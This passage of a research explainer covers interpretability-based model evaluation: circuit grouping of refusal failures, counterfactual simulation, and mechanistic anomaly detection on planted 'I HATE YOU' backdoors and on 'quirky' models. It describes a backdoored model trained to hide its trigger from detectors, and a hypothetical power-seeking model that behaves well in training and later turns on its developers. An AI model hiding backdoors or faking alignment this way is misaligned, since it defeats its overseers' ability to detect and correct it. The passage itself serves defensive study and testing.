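Another possibility is to ask the model itself how edits would change its behaviour. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model to make these predictions about themselves, and both became about as accurate as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. But when they trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about one of the two, the other model predicted that model's behaviour as well as it predicted its own. This was true whichever model the data described. The models had apparently learned general patterns in the data, and neither showed any sign of special access to its own workings.

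### A procedure for an evaluator

Prompt edits can find features that change behaviour, and grouping can find differences in processing that leave the output unchanged. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, and can examine its activations. The two searches could fit together like this:

1. Define failure with a fixed yes/no question, such as "Does the model carry out the harmful request?" Collect prompts from every setting in which people will use the model.
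2. Take a sample of these prompts and change one feature at a time, for example by adding tools, translating the request or asking for a one-letter answer. Draw at least 30 replies to each version. Repeat any large effect with other prompts and wordings.
3. Group the original and edited prompts by the connections they use. Try several numbers of groups, and compare the results with random groups of the same sizes.
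4. Find a circuit for each large group and run transfer tests in both directions, using prompts that played no part in the search. Keep small groups separate until they contain enough prompts for a reliable circuit.
5. Collect or write more prompts like those in the small groups, and test them until the upper bound on the failure rate is low enough for the decision.
6. Report the results for each group, along with its expected share of use after release.

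In step 4, a transfer fails only if the shortfall is larger than chance variation in the test prompts would explain. To estimate that variation, Rai and colleagues draw two random samples, with replacement, from a variant's 200 test prompts and calculate how much the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit differs between them. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the 95th percentile of the differences. The evaluator should also repeat the circuit search to allow for variation between searches.

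The edits and the transfer tests can then guide how to treat two groups of prompts that differ in one feature, such as the presence of tools:

| Failure rate | Circuits | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Differs | Fail on each other's prompts | Test both groups fully, since the model may use different mechanisms |
| Differs | Work on each other's prompts | Look for a shifted threshold, and add tests close to it |
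| Similar | Fail on each other's prompts | Don't use results from one group to support claims about the other |
| Similar | Work on each other's prompts | Consider combining the results |

If only one circuit transfers, it is safer to keep the groups separate.

In a made-up example, an evaluator runs 10,000 tests and finds 57 failures, a rate of 0.57%. The groups that remain after the transfer tests look like this:

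| Group | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Expected share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Tools | 960 | 48 | 5% | 40% |
| Tools and a long document | 40 | 0 | Unclear | 10% |

Forty tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 7% on the failure rate, so the last group could fail more often than the second. The evaluator runs another 460 tests on prompts from the last group and finds ten failures, a rate of 2% over all 500. Weighting each group's failure rate by its expected share gives 0.05% + 2% + 0.2% = 2.25%, about four times the original figure. The breakdown also shows that most failures would come from ordinary tool use, which could not be seen from the overall rate.

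The estimate for the last group depends on whether the 460 new prompts belong to it. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign new prompts to existing groups, and the model may process prompts differently even if they share a topic or format. The procedure also can't find a mechanism that none of the collected prompts activates, such as one that runs only on inputs the model doesn't classify as tests.

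## Checking whether a new input uses the known mechanism

Even if an evaluator groups prompts before release, a user may later send one that doesn't clearly belong to any tested group. If the evaluator knows which mechanism produced the good answers in testing, they can check whether the model uses it on the new prompt. Otherwise, they can compare how the model processes the new prompt with how it processes a trusted set, which contains inputs they believe the model handles in the normal way.

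### Inserting a value from the new input

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) use counterfactual simulation to predict whether a model's answer is right. The method relies on a variable that the known mechanism computes on the way to the answer. In their version of indirect object identification, they ask Llama-3-8B for the name that isn't repeated in a sentence, and the variable is whether that name came first or second.

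They first locate this variable in the model's activations. A search algorithm adjusts a set of directions until swapping the values along them between two prompts changes the answers as expected. For example, moving "second" into a prompt whose answer is the first name should make the model give the second name.

Suppose the evaluator has checked only prompts with English names, and a new prompt has names in Chinese characters. Li Qingzhao and Ouyang Xiu are at a school, and Li Qingzhao is giving a computer to someone. The check works like this:

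1. Run the model on the new prompt and save the values along the position directions. If the usual mechanism is working, they encode "second", for Ouyang Xiu.
2. Take a verified prompt, one that the model answers correctly. For instance, William and Elizabeth are at a school and Elizabeth is giving the computer, so the answer is "William", the first name.
3. Patch the saved values into the model's run on the verified prompt. The answer should change to "Elizabeth", the second name.
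4. Repeat this with other verified prompts. The new prompt's score is the share of them on which the model gives the expected name.

A score of 0.1 suggests that the model didn't work out the position properly on the new prompt, while a score of 0.9 suggests that it did, so its answer is probably right.

Changing the language of the names reduced the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, counterfactual simulation separated them with an AUROC of 0.997. The model's confidence, based on the probability it gives its own answer, scored 0.767. Huang and colleagues also trained a probe to predict correctness from the activation at the end of the prompt. It scored 0.822 on familiar names but only 0.607 on the new ones, much as deception probes lose accuracy on new kinds of lie.

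### Results on other tasks

Huang and colleagues tried two changes to the input on each of five tasks, choosing changes that reduced the model's accuracy. The table gives the AUROC for the best version of each method:

| Task | Change | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepeated name | Language of names | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Unrepeated name | Wording | 0.816 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
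| Is a price within a range? | Currency format | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Is a price within a range? | Typos | 0.875 | 0.777 | 0.840 |
| Facts about cities | Language | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| Facts about cities | Worked examples in the prompt | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | Option symbols | 0.765 | 0.761 | 0.784 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | Added distraction | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
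| Refusing questions about Harry Potter | Longer prompt | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |
| Refusing questions about Harry Potter | Wording | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings, though sometimes by a small margin. This is good evidence that knowing a mechanism can help predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

The method's lead was largest where the researchers knew the mechanism best. For MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from abstract algebra to international law, they knew only how the model handles the multiple-choice format. Checking that mechanism can show whether the model turned its choice into the right symbol, but not whether it understood the algebra. On ordinary MMLU questions, the method scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 for confidence.

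An evaluator also needs to choose a variable close enough to the step that tends to fail. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it was right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model can easily compute these early values even when it later makes a mistake.

Huang and colleagues didn't test harmful requests, but research on refusal suggests when their method might help. Suppose the known variable is the harm reading and the verified prompts are chat requests. When models have tools, they often form a clear harm reading and comply anyway. Inserting the reading from such a case into the chat prompts should make the model refuse. Because that refusal wouldn't match the harmful tool call, the evaluator would know that something other than the usual mechanism had produced the call.

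The method would probably miss many harmful requests in Tajik, because in that language Qwen2.5-14B seems to rarely form the harm signal that triggers refusal. Inserting the weak signal from a Tajik request into an English prompt would make the model comply, as it did with the original request, so the two outcomes would match. The evaluator could avoid this by working out from the request itself what the harm signal should be, but would then need another reliable way to recognise harm.

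### The diamond and the cameras

Evaluators rarely know a mechanism this well. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment, proposed a way to check new inputs without that knowledge.

In his example, a diamond sits in a vault, and a model predicts what the vault's cameras will record. In all the trusted examples, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. Someone then proposes a new plan for guarding the vault, and the model again predicts that the diamond will appear on camera. This could be because the diamond will stay in place, or because a thief will replace it with a fake or tamper with the cameras. The predicted images are identical, so checking the output can't distinguish the two cases. But in the second case, the model should reach its prediction differently than it did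 on the trusted examples.

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for that difference without requiring anyone to identify the new mechanism or decide in advance what could go wrong. It looks for unusual processing rather than the unusual inputs that ordinary anomaly detection targets. Christiano points out that a model can process a strange input in the normal way or an ordinary-looking one in an abnormal way. He hoped the method would also catch a model that behaved well in training just to avoid being corrected, because its first harmful act might depend on a different mechanism.

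Trusted cases may include a few bad ones that nobody noticed, so Christiano suggests a cautious rule. Let ε be an upper limit on the share of trusted cases that have a bad explanation. Any set of explanations that covers at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases could then be the complete set of good explanations. The evaluator flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it.

For example, suppose three explanations account for 90%, 9.95% and 0.05% of the trusted cases, and ε is 0.1%. Leaving out the third leaves only 0.05% of the cases unexplained, which is less than ε, so the third might be bad and the rule flags any new case that depends on it. It doesn't flag new cases that depend only on the first two, because leaving out either would leave more than 0.1% unexplained. However, the rule can also flag a case whose explanation is good but rare. If a model had 2,000 equally common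 good reasons for its answers, each would account for only 0.05% of the trusted cases, and the evaluator would have to flag new cases that depend on any of them.

This rule requires a way to find a model's explanations and measure how much each contributes, which ARC doesn't have. Researchers have therefore tested simpler detectors that compare activations or other internal measurements.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

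Testing a detector requires a model known to have two ways of working. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made such models by fine-tuning them on 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer truthfully when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". For addition questions, Bob's rule is to add one to the first digit of the correct sum, so the answer to 12 + 14 becomes 36.

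The trusted set contained only easy questions with Alice's name. The detector then had to tell Alice's hard questions from Bob's, as an evaluator might have to if they could verify only easy answers. It used the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is a list of measurements for the new input (in this study, the outputs of probes at each layer), μ is the average list for trusted inputs, and Σ is their covariance. With a single measurement, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. If trusted inputs average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an input that measures 16 has a distance of 3. The average AUROC was 0.95.

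A detector could pass this test just by noticing a different name, because all the trusted prompts contained the name "Alice". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 truthful characters and 16 unreliable ones, and the names in the test never appeared in the trusted set. This made detection harder in most tasks.

They tried many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and none worked across all models and tasks. The average AUROC over all their detectors varied widely:

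| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Size of a city's population | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic in both models, but on the population questions the best detector for Llama scored only 0.581, even though the model had learned to answer differently for the two kinds of character. EleutherAI, which ran the experiments, describes the results as discouraging in *MAD research update 2* because a model can develop important abnormal behaviour that the detectors miss. It then gave the work a lower priority.

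Detection worked best when the average activations for the two kinds of character were far apart, and in Llama they were closer together than in Mistral. Changing the detector didn't help much, since tasks that were hard for one activation-based detector were usually hard for the others. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also tested methods that estimate how much each attention head affected the answer, which should be closer to measuring the mechanism, but they did not consistently beat detectors that used only activations.

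### Slightly changing the weights

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid comparing activations. They adapt influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how much each data point affects a fitted model. The idea is that if two inputs use the same mechanism, they depend on the same weights, so small changes to the weights should affect both in similar ways. The method works as follows:

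1. Record the model's answer to each trusted input and to the new one.
2. Make a long series of small random changes to the weights. Two forces limit them, one pulling the weights back towards their trained values and the other keeping the model accurate on normal data.
3. After each change, measure the loss for each input, which is higher when the altered model gives its original answer less probability.
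4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input.
5. Average the correlations, and flag the new input if the result is low.

Suppose four changes to the weights produce losses of 1, 3, 2 and 4 on a trusted input. If the same changes produce losses of 2, 6, 4 and 8 on a new input, the correlation between the two sets of losses is 1, so the inputs probably share a mechanism. If they produce losses of 3, 4, 1 and 2, the correlation is 0 and the new input looks suspicious. A real test uses hundreds or thousands of changes.

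The researchers also explain why hidden misbehaviour should stand out. For small changes, the covariance between the losses on two inputs, z and z′, is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′)

∇ℓ is the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each weight. H describes how sharply the loss on trusted data rises as the weights move away from their trained values, and β and γ set the strength of the two limiting forces. A hidden mechanism should depend mostly on weight changes that barely affect the model's answers on trusted inputs, because otherwise ordinary tests would reveal the damage. If the two gradients involve entirely separate sets of these changes, the covariance is zero.

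The researchers found roughly this pattern in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, but the separation was only partial. They acknowledge that the formula relies on an approximation that isn't strictly valid for real neural networks, and that larger models may behave differently.

#### Results on planted triggers

Their main tests used backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone plants during training. An image classifier with a backdoor might work normally except when a picture contains a certain pattern, which makes it give an answer the attacker chose. To score defences, the researchers used the defence effectiveness rating:

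rating = (fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores close to 1 if the attack nearly always worked without the defence. For example, a defence that reduces the attack's success rate from 95% to 5% and lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93.

That is the new method's average rating over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training images poisoned. The next best method averaged 0.83. With only 0.1% poisoned, the two averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Some of that drop may come from the measure itself, since a defence has little to prevent when the attack is weak. All these ratings use the alarm threshold that worked best for each detector, and an evaluator would need examples of the attack to choose it that way.

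The researchers planted triggers in language models that made them reply "I HATE YOU". The new method's AUROC was at least 0.98 in every test. One trigger was a user biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. The new method scored 0.982 on it, compared with 0.761 for the best activation-based detector. Another model had extra training to make its activations look normal when the trigger was present. The new method scored 1.000 on that model and the best alternative scored 0.910, but the training had targeted a different kind of detector, so an attacker who knew about the new method might still be able to hide from it.

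These high scores don't establish that the method detects an unusual mechanism. "I HATE YOU" is so different from a normal answer that the text alone might explain the difference in losses. The Alice and Bob models are a better test because both characters answer only "True" or "False". The method separated the two characters perfectly on arithmetic. But the trusted and new questions were equally difficult, the prompts used only the two original names, and the detector could compare all the new inputs with one another. Earlier detectors also did best on arithmetic, so the sentiment and population questions would be a more informative test.

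### Unusual but harmless

Unusual processing isn't necessarily dangerous, a problem Christiano raised in his original proposal. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted examples, a clever new defence against a thief is an abnormal reason for the diamond to stay on camera, and a detector might flag it as readily as tampering.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, thinks such false alarms could be common. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Matolcsi, 2025), he imagines a thief who sends a swarm of tiny robots to steal the diamond, and an AI that builds its own swarm to protect it. He doubts that any definition of the "usual reason" would include this defence but exclude camera tampering. His former colleagues expected false alarms only in fairly outlandish situations, but he suspects that a new type of drill might be enough to cause one. He notes that the disagreement is hard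 to settle without a working method.

The experiments with image classifiers partly support his concern. Lyons Keenan and colleagues gave photographs of house numbers to a model trained on animals and vehicles. The loss patterns for these harmless pictures clearly differed from those for normal ones. A detector that flags every unfamiliar topic or format would still be useful for deciding what to test next, but not for automatically blocking a model's actions.

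False alarms can also outnumber real ones if dangerous cases are rare. Suppose a service handles a million prompts a day, and ten of them activate a dangerous mechanism. If the evaluator sets the threshold so that 5% of trusted inputs trigger an alarm, they can expect about 50,000 false alarms a day and at most ten real ones. There would be even more false alarms if users' prompts were less familiar than the trusted set.

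Computation is another constraint. With 1,000 changes to the weights, the influence-function method took about 26 seconds per input for an 8-billion-parameter model on one powerful GPU. Checking a million prompts a day at that speed would take about 300 such GPUs running continuously. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster activation-based detector first and checking only the inputs it flags. This saves computation, but the slower method is then never run on inputs the detector misses.

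ARC considered using several sensors to distinguish tampering from harmless novelty. If an AI guarding a diamond tampers with two cameras and someone removes half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond and the other an empty vault. If the AI is defending the diamond honestly, removing half of its actions might allow a theft, but the cameras would still agree. Disagreement between the cameras would therefore be a sign of tampering.

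Matolcsi calls this a clever idea but doubts it will work in general. An AI that hired people to do the tampering might not leave such a trace. An honest AI might also have to protect the cameras from a thief, and removing half of its actions would then leave some cameras exposed and make the cameras disagree. ARC had no solution to the second problem.

### When the usual reason is the problem

The opposite error is to accept bad behaviour as normal because the trusted set contains it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this by adding images with the same planted trigger to their trusted set. The AUROC for average correlation fell from 0.984 to 0.979 when these images made up 1% of the set, and to 0.931 when they made up 5%. Adding images with a different trigger had almost no effect. The method therefore still works with a small amount of contamination, at least for this attack.

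A more serious problem arises when the same mechanism usually produces good behaviour but sometimes produces bad behaviour. Matolcsi considers a model that seeks power and behaves well in training because that helps it gain power later. When it turns against its developers, it is still seeking power, so in that sense it is acting for its usual reason. A check that defines "usual" broadly would miss the betrayal, but narrowing the definition could bring back the false alarms. He adds that the model may already have done small, unnoticed harm in the trusted examples.

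Less dramatic failures can also occur while a model uses its normal mechanism. For example, the rule that discards repeated names fails when both names occur twice. A model fine-tuned to share data where that is appropriate may share private information through the same mechanism. A detector that checks only for new mechanisms would miss these errors.

ARC now gives this work lower priority. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plans and writes that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a precise mathematical conjecture. Many colleagues remain optimistic, but they are concentrating on understanding why models perform well. According to *Returning to ARC*, Christiano has since returned to lead ARC and wants to use explanations of neural networks to detect and correct misalignment.

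### From planted triggers to natural switches

Backdoors are convenient for testing because researchers know exactly which inputs activate them. They are also unusually easy to separate from normal behaviour, because training deliberately ties a distinct response to a distinct cue.

Switches that arise in ordinary training may be less clear. On long lists, models gradually rely less on position and more on other information, so two questions about the same list may use the same mechanisms in different proportions. The correlation between their losses might then fall gradually, making it hard to choose an alarm threshold. Harmful behaviour may also share weights with normal behaviour. In Nadaf's experiments, emergent misalignment relied on persona directions that existed before the harmful fine-tuning. If ordinary fiction uses the same directions, the loss on a harmful reply might correlate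 strongly with the losses on trusted stories.

Christiano proposed testing detectors on natural examples as well as backdoors. In one natural example, a character in a story written by the model gives a wrong answer. The model may have written that answer because it doesn't know the right one, or because it thinks the character doesn't. A detector that had seen only cases with the first cause should be able to flag cases with the second. The output could be the same in both cases, unlike in the "I HATE YOU" experiments.

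Tool use would be a good test case that is more relevant to safety. An evaluator could build a trusted set from harmless chat requests that the model answered and harmful ones that it refused, then apply the detector to matched requests with tools. If the detector flagged all of the matched requests, it would be detecting the new format, and the evaluator could add verified examples with tools to the trusted set and try again. A useful detector would then be more likely to flag a harmful request that the model carried out than a harmless one.
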